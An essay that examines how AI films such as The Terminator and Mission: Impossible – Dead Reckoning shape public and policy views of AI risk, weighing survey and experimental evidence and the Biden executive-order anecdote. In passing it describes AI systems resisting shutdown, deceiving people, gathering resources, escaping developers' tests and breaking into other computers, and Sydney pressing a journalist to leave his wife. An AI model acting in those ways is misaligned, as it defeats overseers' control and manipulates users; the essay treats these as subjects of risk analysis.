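The makers of *The Terminator* had no way of knowing whether a real superintelligence would be dangerous, and a murderous computer made a good villain either way. The two probabilities in the brackets are therefore about equal, so their ratio is about one and the odds don't change. Somebody who thought the danger had a 5 per cent chance of being real before seeing the film should still think so afterwards, even if the film terrified them. The ratio differs from one only if the film-makers know something about the danger, as the writers of *WarGames* did after talking to Willis Ware, and in that case the evidence really comes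 from Ware.

The dismissal is partly right, because the exact plot of a film almost never happens. Every event in the plot would have to occur, so the whole plot can't be more probable than any one of its events. But refuting the whole plot doesn't refute each event in it. A time-travelling robot may be impossible while loss of control, which is also part of Skynet's story, remains quite likely.

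A better objection is that people's fear of AI comes partly from fiction. The 2024 paper *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* argues that people overestimate the danger of an armed AI exterminating humanity and underestimate the harm that existing algorithms do, partly because fiction has shaped their expectations. If people would have feared AI whether or not it was dangerous, the number of frightened people is weak evidence that it is dangerous. That is a good reason to discount a poll but not an argument, since a reader can check the steps of Bostrom's reasoning without knowing whether films influenced him.

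The history is also less one-sided than the objection implies. Fiction did raise the idea early: *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot", ends with the robots destroying their makers. But Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and in the mid-1960s the statistician I. J. Good described how a machine might design a cleverer one, which could then do the same. Good later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so in that case the idea passed from a scientist to a film.

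After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the columnist Rich Lowry cited *The Terminator* as a reason to doubt an AI apocalypse. Lowry (2026), in *Will AI destroy humanity?*, argues that everyone has seen how the film ends, so nobody would be foolish enough to give a computer control of nuclear weapons. He may well be right about nuclear weapons. Stuart Russell, who testified to the Senate in 2023, mentioned that America and China had both said AI should not decide to launch them. But this rules out only one route to disaster. Lowry's argument also implies that *The Terminator* helped to keep the world safe. He adds that ChatGPT can get basic sums wrong, but he wrote this a few weeks before the run of mathematical discoveries that Christiano described in Toronto.

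Other commentators that month relied more on tone. Steven Greenhut's *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (R Street Institute, 2026) begins by saying that people "steeped in dystopian movies" might find themselves planning a bunker. This is a friendly way to calm readers, but they were frightened by a statement from Coxon, who had worked at two AI companies. Whether he was right depends on what he knew, not on readers' taste in films.

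### Fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent his career warning about AI, wrote the best-known account of the other charge, that films distort the warning. He published *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* in October 2007, eighteen years before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He had coined the phrase in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*, which defines the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements "invented and selected for the purpose of writing fiction". He complains that when he brings up advanced AI, people respond more than half the time with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots.

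Nobody in these conversations believes that the films are true, so Yudkowsky has to explain what the mistake is. He begins by distinguishing storytelling from forecasting, since stories need a contest that the audience can enjoy. He cites Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without anyone taking its place. That may be much more likely than heroes repelling an army of robots, but it would be dull to watch.

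A story also can't leave its details uncertain. Yudkowsky demonstrates this with a parody whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45. An author has to specify details that a forecaster could admit to not knowing. Readers then remember dozens of these arbitrary choices together under a short name, such as "the Matrix scenario".

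He next argues that singling out one possibility from a very large number takes evidence, which he measures in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. A scenario as specific as *The Matrix* might be one of 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. Reducing these to four would take 98 bits, and picking the right one would take only two more. Nearly all of the evidence is therefore needed to find out which scenarios deserve attention. A person who opens with "Will AI put us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*?" has skipped that step and started with a scenario that a screenwriter chose for other reasons.

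Films then set the terms of the discussion. *The Matrix* suggests marching armies and a long war between us and them, so people ask who will win rather than how many kinds of mind an AI could have, or how much depends on how its makers set it up at the start. Yudkowsky compares this to a gun control debate in which one side must first deny being a "shooting freak".

He has noticed that people treat films more as history than as prophecy. Nobody hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's attack, yet people say "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" as if it were a real war on another planet. He once did the same himself. When somebody cited a weak character in a science-fiction novel as evidence about brain implants, he replied indignantly that the man had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending a fictional character's abilities.

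Most of Yudkowsky's argument is convincing, but one step relies on experiments in which glimpsing a single word strongly shifted people's probability estimates, and psychologists have since failed to reproduce many results of that kind. He also offers anecdotes about conversations, but doesn't show how many people reasoned this way or whether it changed what they did. His logical point doesn't depend on the psychology, because an invented event is not evidence, however it affects the people who watch it.

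His objection applies to both sides. A senator who says "that's just *The Terminator*" is reasoning from fiction as much as one who wants to ban robots because of it. The objection also applies to some extent to *AI 2027*, which had to follow one course of events and specify details such as a 6–4 committee vote. Its defence is that the events were picked for plausibility and tested in exercises, and that the estimates of the dates were published separately. That makes the scenario a forecast rather than fiction, but a reader who remembers only the story may still be more confident in the details than the forecasters are. Soares's comparison with a football match avoids this problem because it predicts the result without the plays.

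### Film AI and the AI in the argument

The usual film villain differs in several ways from the system that Bostrom and Russell describe, and each difference could lead an official to take the wrong precaution.

| | AI in a typical film | AI in the risk argument | Mistake a leader might make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | It becomes conscious | It becomes very competent | Testing for self-awareness |
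| Motive | It hates or fears people | It pursues a goal that its makers did not intend | Looking for hostility |
| Means | Robots and missiles | Messages, money, hired people and other computers | Guarding weapons and neglecting networks |
| Timing | It revolts openly | It may cooperate until nobody can stop it | Waiting for the revolt |
| Ending | A hero beats it | People may not get a second attempt | Counting on a fight |

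In July 2023, the month *Dead Reckoning* reached cinemas, Russell warned Congress against mistaking consciousness for the main danger of AI. In a footnote to his *Written Testimony*, he says that *Dead Reckoning*, *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina* would have people believe that the main worry is machines unexpectedly becoming conscious. "In fact, competence is the problem", he writes, as it is for someone who loses to a better chess program, which has no feelings about the player. In Russell's field, a machine is defined as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, which does not require consciousness.

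Russell then explains how an obedient machine could do harm, using the legend of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got what he asked for. An AI pursues the objective people give it, which may leave out something they care about. He sees this already happening on social media. Companies told simple algorithms to maximise clicks, and he argues that the algorithms learned to change users into people whose clicks are easier to predict. A more intelligent system with a faulty objective could resist interference and gather resources, as Bostrom argued, and deceive people about its intentions. It would not need a body or built-in weapons, since AI systems can already send emails, hire people and buy services online, including the manufacture of DNA.

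Russell thinks films get some things about AI right. Language models learn by imitating what people write, and people write with goals of their own, such as winning an argument or finding a husband. The models may pick up such goals, and nobody can look inside them to check. He cites a February 2023 conversation in which a Microsoft chatbot calling itself Sydney told a journalist at length that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. The idea of an AI with human-sounding motives therefore isn't absurd, although the AI would have acquired them by imitating people rather than by becoming conscious.

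*The Terminator* is also partly right about shutdown. Skynet attacks when its operators try to switch it off, and Bostrom would expect a system with almost any goal to resist that. Neither the robot skeletons nor the hatred of humanity is needed to explain this resistance.

An official who has absorbed the film may write the wrong clause into a bill, as Sherman arguably did by putting self-awareness at the top of his list. Russell asked Congress for rules about behaviour that inspectors can observe. For example, he wanted the government to immediately take off the market any system that copies itself or breaks into other computers. He also wanted every developer to have a proven way to shut down a system and any copies, and to use it when certain signs appear. Legislators therefore have good reason to want a kill switch, but it is much more useful if somebody has decided beforehand what should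 trigger it than if everyone is waiting for an open attack.

### Why films look like this

*Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report by the Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, tries to explain the pattern. Participants in its four workshops, more than 150 scientists, scholars, journalists, politicians and others, concluded that writers give machines human bodies because humans are the most intelligent creatures we know, because we imagine robots doing the jobs of human servants, and because cinema needs actors. Conflict also holds an audience's attention better than a world in which everything goes well, and studios prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes. Lana Wachowski, who co-directed *The Matrix*, said that "Originality cannot be economically modelled." British newspapers then illustrate stories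 about AI safety with a picture of the Terminator.

Japanese fiction more often presents intelligent machines as friends or tools. *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), the Royal Society's news release for the report, contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a pudgy robot cat.

*Position* (2024), a paper against exaggerated claims for AI, cites a 2021 study by Saffari and colleagues of 134 highly rated science-fiction films. Of the 108 AI robots they examined, 74 had a human shape, and 68 of those could converse and deal with people at almost a human level. But because the study sampled robots, it can't show how often film-makers choose a disembodied AI such as the Entity.

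Films do seem right to focus on control. A researcher at the first workshop had analysed the subtitles of more than 100,000 films and found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in those about AI. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal found something similar when they surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*. They sort what people imagine into four hopes, each paired with a fear. The hope that AI will make us powerful, for instance, is paired with the fear that it will rise up against us. In each pair, the difference between the hope and the fear is whether people stay in control. A leader who learned from films that control is the central issue would be right, but films are less reliable about how people would lose it.

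The Royal Society's report describes two ways distorted stories about AI could influence governments. Policymakers may believe the stories, or they may respond to them because voters believe them. False fears could then lead to rules that stifle a useful technology, or to time wasted on problems that never arrive, while stories about robots draw attention away from bias and privacy. The report names no law or official influenced in this way and, by its own account, is not based on a systematic review of the research. Some participants with experience of nuclear power, however, thought public fear had been partly helpful, because it made engineers take safety seriously from early on.

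Calling a fear false requires a judgment about the technology, and the report's judgment now looks too confident. It described many of the common stories about AI as "decades if not centuries away" from reality, but by 2026 AI models had escaped from their developers' tests. If a panel had persuaded ministers in 2018 to ignore everything that sounded like a film, they would have been less prepared for 2026.

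### Do people get their picture of AI from films?

Obernolte assumed that an average American asked about the dangers of AI would describe *The Terminator*. The closest thing to a test of this is a British survey. For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people, selected and weighted to represent the population, and asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 answers, about 42 per cent were plausible accounts of computers doing things that normally need a mind. A quarter mentioned robots, including one that read simply "scary robots".

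Only 14 people mentioned fiction. Six of them named Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, and two named *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues say these numbers are too small to support any conclusion about the influence of films. They also asked people what AI is, not what is dangerous about it, and someone can get the idea of a killer robot from a film without naming the film. Even so, the survey gives Obernolte's claim little support.

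The researchers also showed everyone eight short predictions and asked for reactions. The one they labelled "uprising" stated that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us:

| Response to "uprising" | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Had heard the idea before | 44% |
| Concerned | 45% |
| Excited | 7% |
| Thought it likely | 30% |
| Thought it unlikely | 16% |

The wording doesn't mention revolt or robots, so a respondent could agree with it after reading Bostrom. These Britons were uneasy about AI in general, and more of them (51 per cent) were concerned about relying too much on machines that replace people in jobs and relationships than about machines taking over. But they were members of the public, and records of private briefings are better evidence of how officials react.

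### "No longer science fiction"

Legislators who take the danger seriously often answer the joke. At a hearing after the one Fox News objected to, Blumenthal said that AI as intelligent as a human being was "very far from science fiction. It is here and now." He also put the latest prediction at one to three years. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists his remarks among signs that politicians are beginning to understand.

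The phrase gets attention, but it implies that the danger deserved to be ignored while it still resembled science fiction, and listeners have to take it on trust that this has changed. The legislators had a better answer once they could cite an incident. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presents Lieu and Moran's bill as a response to an "unprecedented" attack by a rogue model. A day later, Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, still described the switch as something to use if AI turned into Skynet. His more serious worry was that the government might shut down a company's technology on a whim. That worry doesn't depend on science fiction, and it deserves an answer.

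So people can keep making the comparison after the facts that made it seem apt no longer hold. The breach proves that models can get out of a test and into someone else's computers, but not that they could defeat a government. An official who cites it as the beginning of *The Terminator* is making the mistake that Yudkowsky described.

Some politicians refer to the film without meaning much by it. The book's website also quotes Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, who refused to vote for "the development of skynet and the rise of the machines". She was objecting to the ten-year suspension of state AI laws that Obernolte had championed, and her stated complaint was that it would destroy federalism. Mentioning Skynet made her point memorable, but it is weak evidence that she had thought about loss of control. The Senate took the suspension out of the bill.

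### Starting from the film

Many campaigners think it is pointless to avoid *The Terminator*, because listeners have already thought of it. The Royal Society's report suggests starting with a familiar film, then explaining which parts are implausible and what researchers know instead. For example, someone could ask a senator why Skynet attacked, agree that it was to avoid being switched off, and then set aside the hatred and the robots. This would convey Bostrom's argument about shutdown in about a minute. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) makes a similar case for fiction in general, arguing that stories let the public openly examine a far-fetched fear, which may turn out to be groundless or may gain a hearing it could not otherwise get.

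Yudkowsky would object that this lets a screenwriter choose where the discussion starts, and that a listener who begins by refuting the film may never get beyond it. He is probably right if the meeting lasts two minutes or the listener wants an excuse to stop. With a curious listener and half an hour, correcting the film takes little time and prevents a misunderstanding that might otherwise persist, since an official may be picturing Skynet without mentioning it.

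The remaining reply is that everything on Obernolte's lists, including fraud, disinformation and the loss of privacy, is real, and loss of control could be real as well. Russell covered bias, fake images, lost jobs and human extinction in a single document for the Senate, and asked for both urgent rules on present harms and basic safety requirements for all systems. Legislators have limited time, so the order in which they address risks matters. But Obernolte's original claim was about which risk is biggest. Ranking the risks requires an estimate of their probability as well as their harm, and the joke about laser eyes doesn't include one. A 1 per cent chance of killing everyone alive is equivalent, on average, to about 80 million deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance is equivalent to about 8,000.

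The two kinds of danger partly overlap. In 2023 Obernolte listed AI's power to influence human behaviour among the dull problems that deserved attention before robots did. Russell used nearly the same problem, algorithms that learned to manipulate people for clicks, as his early example of a machine pursuing an objective its makers had got wrong.

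## The view that the influence is overstated

Sceptics doubt that films make a difference, whether by alerting leaders or by misleading them, as some people claim. The sceptics think most leaders said to have been influenced were already worried or would have acted anyway, and that journalists presented a minor detail as a cause. Their best example is the claim that President Biden signed an order on AI because he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning*.

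### What the Associated Press reported

The claim goes back to a single Associated Press report, *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), published on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed the order. The report also describes how he prepared. His science advisory council discussed AI at two meetings and his Cabinet at two more, and he questioned technology executives and civil society groups at several gatherings. On the Thursday before the signing, a meeting to finish the order was scheduled for 30 minutes and lasted 70.

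Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, told the reporters that Biden "was as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Reed was talking about demonstrations of real AI. Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, some bad poetry, and voice cloning, which can turn a three-second recording into an entire fake conversation. In an earlier version of the report, Boak and O'Brien write that the possibility of false images and sounds led Biden to prioritize labelling and watermarking AI output. He also wanted to stop scammers from phoning older Americans in the voice of a relative.

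The film comes after all this, as an example of how AI seemed to come up wherever Biden went. He watched it while relaxing at Camp David one weekend, and the villain turned out to be an AI. Reed, who watched it with him, said that "if he hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI" before the film, "he saw plenty more to worry about."

Reed had just described a president who was already concerned, but his sentence, taken literally, is about one who was not. People usually talk this way to mean that someone was already worried and that the latest news did nothing to calm him. "Plenty more" could mean that the film added some worry. But Reed did not repeat anything Biden said after the film, and neither he nor the reporters connected the film with the order.

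### Six headlines from one remark

The political scientist Daniel Drezner, in *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, collected six headlines that other outlets wrote from this anecdote. Drezner is not hostile to the idea that fiction affects policy, having written a book that uses zombies to explain international relations. The headlines vary in how far they depart from what Reed said:

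| Outlet | Claim in the headline | Support in Reed's remark |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Biden's concern about AI grew after the film | Some |
| IGN | Biden is more worried about AI after the film | Some |
| *The Times* of London | The film "stoked" his fears | Some |
| *Entertainment Weekly* | He signed the order after watching the film | True as a sequence of events |
| *People* | He felt more pressure to create safeguards after the film | None |
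| The A.V. Club | He started taking AI seriously after the film | None; Reed implied the opposite |

Drezner thinks all six headlines suggest that the film inspired the order. That slightly overstates the first three, which are only about Biden's state of mind, but the order was in the news that week, and a reader who saw only the headline would probably have made the connection. Drezner also found that none of the six articles contained any information about the order beyond the Associated Press report, so together they are no stronger as evidence than the one remark they repeat.

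Some of the articles contradict their own headlines. The A.V. Club's *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission* says further down that the film was not the only thing that convinced him. *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order*, published in *Fortune* (Hagy and Jones, 2023), identifies the film as that factor, but also says that the order was months in the making and that Biden was alarmed by AI before he saw the film.

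Others misreported the evidence. The film site World of Reel (2023) cited the Associated Press as saying that Biden's concern "grew exponentially" after the screening, but Boak and O'Brien's AP article did not say this. *Biden Got Freaked Out About AI and National Security* (2023), on Military.com, mentions the fake images and cloned voices but says the film "particularly alarmed" Biden, whereas Reed had used the word "alarmed" about the demonstrations. Drezner thinks Biden was influenced more by the fakes and Reed more by the film.

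### A test by dates

If the film led to the order, work on the order should have begun after Biden saw it, or at least changed direction then.

*Dead Reckoning* premiered in Rome on 19 June 2023 and opened in American cinemas on 12 July. The White House was working on AI well before that. Boak (2023) recalls in *Biden discusses risks, promises of artificial intelligence with tech leaders* that in May Biden had told the heads of leading AI companies that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". By 20 June, the date of Boak's report, the office of Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, was preparing a set of government actions on AI, and top officials were meeting about it two or three times a week. That day Biden (2023) said in *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence* that he had discussed the risks with his science advisers earlier in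 the year.

Nobody has published the date of the screening, but public records narrow it down. Reporters who take turns following the president share their notes, called pool reports. *Pool Reports of July 14, 2023* (Puzzanghera, 2023) records that Reed flew to Camp David with Biden on the Friday after the film opened, and *Pool Reports of July 16, 2023* (Petrizzo, 2023) lists him on the flight back on Sunday. The daily record of the White House (2023) shows only one other stay there before early September, a Thursday night in August before a summit with the leaders of Japan and South Korea, which does not fit a relaxing weekend. Biden spent the later weekends of September in Delaware or Washington. The weekend of 14 July is therefore the most likely date, though he could have seen the film in October, which would fit Hagy and Jones's statement that he watched it "recently".

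On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies had voluntarily committed to testing their AI systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to developing ways to mark AI-made content. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) adds that the administration was "currently developing an executive order". At the ceremony Biden promised executive action "in the weeks ahead", according to Smith (2023), in *Pool Reports of July 21, 2023*.

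The most likely date for Biden's viewing of the film is five days before the White House announced that it was working on an order. By the time of that announcement, the administration had also consulted twenty foreign governments about the commitments, which would have taken longer than five days, and the commitments already included testing and watermarking. There is still a weak case for crediting the film, because the June reports refer to "actions" and not to an executive order. If Biden instead saw the film in October, the order was already almost finished.

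The contents of the order also fit the meetings better than the film. Biden did not mention *Dead Reckoning* in his speech at the signing (White House, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, 2023). He talked about a fake recording of himself ("When the hell did I say that?") and about scammers who clone voices. The order required developers of the most powerful systems to give the government their test results. It also covered watermarks, privacy, discrimination in housing and the effects of AI on jobs, most of which have no counterpart in the film. The order comes closest to describing the Entity in its definition of the most powerful models, which covers those that could evade human control through deception. Bostrom and others had been writing about that possibility for years, so the drafters could have drawn on that work without the film.

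### Other stories about where the order came from

Obama's involvement competes with the film as an explanation for Biden's AI executive order. Four days after the signing, Landers and Barr (2023) reported in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* that aides were crediting the former president. The Blaze, citing NBC News, reported that the two men spoke by phone about AI in June. Biden then asked Obama to work with Biden's staff on a policy, and Obama kept in touch with Zients and Reed.

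*The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (Levy, 2024) begins with Biden's science adviser carrying a laptop into the Oval Office in March 2023 to show him what AI could do, and turns to his executive order on AI in the next sentence. Levy then gives the credit to ChatGPT, which had made AI a public subject. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* focuses on outside advisers and the donors who funded them.

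Much like the film story, each of these accounts traces the order to one striking cause. They can all be partly true. Obama may have helped with the drafting, and a demonstration in March may have caught Biden's interest. But the more people and events contributed, the less the film explains, and several of these accounts, unlike the film story, describe what somebody did.

### Why the anecdotes grow

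Drezner points out that readers know far more about a *Mission: Impossible* film than about AI. A journalist can describe the Entity in one sentence. Cabinet meetings are private, and an accurate account of two of them would probably interest few people. Entertainment sites had no reason to cover an executive order until it was linked to a Tom Cruise film.

Many of the people involved also benefit from exaggerating the influence. A studio gets free publicity, a writer or campaigner can tell donors that the work reached the president, and a White House can present its leader as someone who thinks about national security even at the weekend. None of this requires anyone to lie. Reed, however, oversaw national AI policy for Biden, according to Tech Policy Press' *Bruce Reed*. Crediting the film with that policy would have made his own contribution look smaller, so he is unlikely to have meant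 to do so.

The most important reason for this view is that nobody records the films that have no effect on leaders. Biden saw *Oppenheimer* at a cinema in Delaware on 1 August 2023, about two weeks after the most likely date that he watched *Dead Reckoning* and three months before he signed the order. The Washington Times (2023) reports that he called it "compelling". *Oppenheimer* is about the physicist who led the building of the first atomic bomb, and its scientists fear what they have made. That is at least as relevant to AI policy as a film about a stolen key. Boak and O'Brien do not mention *Oppenheimer*. If Reed had brought it up, the same outlets could have written the same story about it.

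The White House's daily record lists Biden's public trip to see *Oppenheimer* but no film at Camp David that July. The public normally learns of a private screening only if an aide talks about it. In an interview quoted in The Hill's *Biden sees ‘Oppenheimer’ night Trump gets indicted on Jan. 6 charges* (2023), Biden said he received a list of the new films available to him. The number he watched is unknown, so nobody can say what share of those preceded a policy on the same subject.

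Coincidence can make films seem influential. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a president watches 50 films a year and one in 25 happens to deal with a subject on which the government will act within four months. Two films a year will seem to have influenced policy, even if films have no influence. Presidents act often enough to make such coincidences likely. Biden's AI order was his 126th executive order in 33 months, or about one every eight days.

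### How far the scepticism goes

The film could have had a small influence on the order even if the order would have come without it. The order would presumably also have come if Biden had missed one of the two Cabinet meetings on AI, and the same is true of the laptop, the bad poetry and perhaps Obama's telephone call. It would be absurd to conclude that none of these influenced the order. When many influences favour the same outcome, removing any one of them may change nothing, although together they changed a great deal. Drezner accepts that the film may have played a small part, calling the popular version "not entirely wrong" and the film's part "modest at best".

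A film might also make a leader act faster without changing what he does. Zients recalled Biden telling him, "We can't move at a normal government pace." Watching a film about a rogue AI could have contributed to that impatience, and the text of the order would not show it. The Associated Press report gives another explanation, which is that Biden thought the government had acted too late on social media and did not want to repeat the mistake.

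The dates are better evidence about Biden's actions than about his beliefs. Brad Sherman's 2007 speech shows that he already feared self-improving machines, but the concerns Reed attributes to Biden were about fake pictures and cloned voices, not about an AI escaping its makers as the Entity does. Biden may well have already heard of that possibility, since hundreds of experts had signed the statement on extinction that May. But if "plenty more to worry about" meant anything specific, it could have meant loss of control. The film also includes an impersonated voice, so it may only have reminded him of the demonstrations.

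### What would settle more of it

Dated drafts of the order would be the most useful evidence. If a draft from early July already defined powerful models partly by their ability to evade human control, that phrase did not come from the film. If the phrase first appeared in late July, it would be worth asking who added it and why, though an expert's memo would still be a likelier source than a film. Historians could not tell from drafts whether the film made officials feel more urgency. They would need Zients's notes or the schedule of deadlines to see whether anyone moved any deadlines up after the screening.

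A diary entry by Biden, or a question he put to his staff the Monday after the screening, would be good evidence of a change in belief. After *WarGames*, Reagan asked a general whether it could really happen and got an answer. Nobody has reported that Biden asked anything about the Entity. Interviewers could ask Zients and Prabhakar what made the president press harder, preferably without mentioning the film, since a witness who hears the story first may remember it as more important than it was. They could also ask Reed, the only person who has described the screening in public, what Biden said when it ended.

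## Whether films and stories change beliefs

Researchers can question ordinary viewers about their beliefs before and after a film, which nobody did with Biden's views on AI when he watched *Dead Reckoning*. They can also choose at random who sees the film. If several hundred people watch it and several hundred similar people don't, any difference in their later answers must come from the film or from chance, and statisticians can estimate how large a difference chance would produce.

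Narrative persuasion is a change of belief or attitude that comes from a story rather than explicit argument. People assume it happens when they blame *The Terminator* for the public's fear of AI, or hope that *AI 2027* will win over senators who would never read a technical paper. Sceptics expect the effect to be weak.

### How a story could change a belief

A reader absorbed in a story has little attention left for arguing with it. In 2000 the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock gave people a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl in a shopping centre, and asked them to circle anything that seemed false. The most absorbed readers circled the least and agreed more with the beliefs the story implied, such as those about how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. Telling people that the story was fiction made no difference. If films about AI work the same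 way, knowing that Skynet is invented may do little to stop viewers' beliefs from changing.

Films may also make a danger seem more likely by making it easy to picture, even if it has never happened. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) uses this heuristic to help explain why news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot drew a stronger public response than years of warnings about extinction.

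The political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave argue that fiction gives people "synthetic experiences" that later affect how they think, as the politics website Good Authority explains the idea. An official who has watched a dozen films about nuclear crises may feel, without quite noticing it, that he has been through a few. An experiment published in 2003 by Elizabeth Marsh and colleagues lends this some support. Participants read short stories containing false facts, later gave some of those facts as answers in a general-knowledge test, and often thought they had known them all along. A leader could likewise pick up an idea about AI from a film and sincerely deny that it came from there.

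In a 2016 meta-analysis, Kurt Braddock and James Dillard combined the results of dozens of experiments on stories. On average, a story moved people towards its message, with a correlation of 0.17 for beliefs and 0.19 for attitudes. A correlation of 0.17 means that the average person who has read the story agrees with its message more than about 63 in 100 of those who haven't. This effect is modest, and an average over stories on many subjects may not hold for films about AI.

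### The "killer robots" experiments

Political scientists have tested the influence of robot films most directly in the debate over autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Paul Scharre, who worked on the Pentagon's policy for such weapons, has wondered whether anyone would fear them if James Cameron had not made the *Terminator* films. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2018) quotes him as being "continually struck" by how much the films influence the debate. The coalition seeking a ban calls itself the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and critics have accused it of frightening the public with the name.

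Charli Carpenter, whose paper *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus* draws on interviews with the campaigners, tested this accusation with a survey of 1,000 Americans. Half of them answered a question about "autonomous weapons" and the other half the same question about "killer robots". The wording hardly changed their answers, Carpenter reported on the blog Duck of Minerva. Most people opposed the weapons under either name, nearly 40 per cent of them strongly. With 500 people in each group, chance can produce a gap of about six percentage points, so the test rules out a large effect of the label but not a small one.

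A reader replied that instead of frightening people, the label might remind them of *The Terminator* and make a serious issue easy to belittle. Carpenter had considered that too, and found little effect in either direction. However, the average effect could also be small if the label frightened some people and amused about as many others.

Carpenter and Kevin Young published a more elaborate experiment in 2018. They showed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and series, several of them about killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half the sample answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons and half afterwards, to test whether thinking about the films changed people's answers. In their summary for Good Authority, Young and Carpenter report that being asked about the films first had no significant effect on the sample as a whole, and neither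 did the label "killer robots". But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and even more so if they had answered the film questions first.

The experiment is good evidence that a passing mention of *The Terminator* does not turn Americans against a technology. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of the film itself, because participants did not watch anything. Nearly every adult American already knows what a killer robot is, so the experiment had no comparison group of people unfamiliar with the idea. If Cameron's films changed the public's picture of robots in the 1980s and 1990s, a reminder decades later would add little, and Young and Carpenter would have found the same result. Scharre's question is about a world without the films, which no survey can sample.

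Young and Carpenter have another reason to doubt that films explain the opposition. When they asked people to explain their views, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons for wanting a human to make the decision to kill. This is some evidence against the influence of films, but people may not recognize that influence, just as Marsh's readers couldn't tell where their facts had come from.

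People's opinions of autonomous weapons seem to depend more on the reasons they are given than on what the weapons are called. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, gave respondents different contexts, and support rose when he presented the weapons as necessary. In Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), he calls this consistent with decades of research on how political leaders' framing of an issue shapes opinion. Carpenter objected in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that all his contexts favoured the weapons. If she had described weapons that "turned on their masters", she wrote, he would have been the first to complain. She is right that this makes his experiment a poor measure of public opinion, but the experiment does show that giving people a reason could shift opinions that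 changing the label had not.

### What the fans' opinions do not prove

The heavy viewers in Young and Carpenter's study chose their own films over many years, and people who already distrust machines may enjoy watching machines go wrong. The study therefore doesn't show that watching a lot of science fiction makes people fear machines.

People who already distrust machines may be more drawn to robot films, which would link the films with distrust even if they changed no one's mind. Suppose that 100 people distrust machines and 100 trust them, and that 60 of the first group and 30 of the second like robot films. Two-thirds of the people who like the films then distrust machines, compared with just over a third of everyone else. The pattern could also come from another trait, such as an interest in technology, which might lead people both to watch the films and to read about what military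 drones do. Researchers can adjust for age, education and politics, but not for traits they haven't measured.

Surveys on other technologies suggest the opposite. Americans who watch more science fiction tend to be more favourable to AI and gene editing. In a February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults, frequent viewers were also more in favour of developing technology to upload human minds to computers, even though television has shown uploaded minds as slaves and torture victims. Frightening stories may make a technology exciting, or people who like new technology may also like stories about it. The survey can't show which explanation is right. Nor could a survey that found frequent viewers more afraid show whether the stories had caused their fear.

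Young and Carpenter's priming result is better evidence about causes, because they randomly chose who answered the film questions first. Reminding fans of the films made them more hostile to autonomous weapons, so something they had taken from the films, or from being fans, affected their answers. But the effect appeared only in a small part of the sample, where chance findings are more common, and it may have lasted less than an hour.

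### The Hunger Games and a humanoid robot

In *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), Jones and Paris report three experiments on dystopian stories, in which citizens live under a cruel government. In the first, one group read an excerpt from *The Hunger Games* and watched scenes from the film, a second group did the same with *Divergent*, and a comparison group did neither. Subjects in the first two groups were about 8 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to say that violent protest or armed rebellion could be justified.

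In their second experiment, Jones and Paris tested whether the effect came from the excitement of watching violence. They showed one group equally violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, which had no such effect. In the third, one group read and watched news reports with the same moral as *The Hunger Games*, about real protests against a corrupt government in Thailand. The reports didn't make people more willing to justify violence, but *The Hunger Games* again did.

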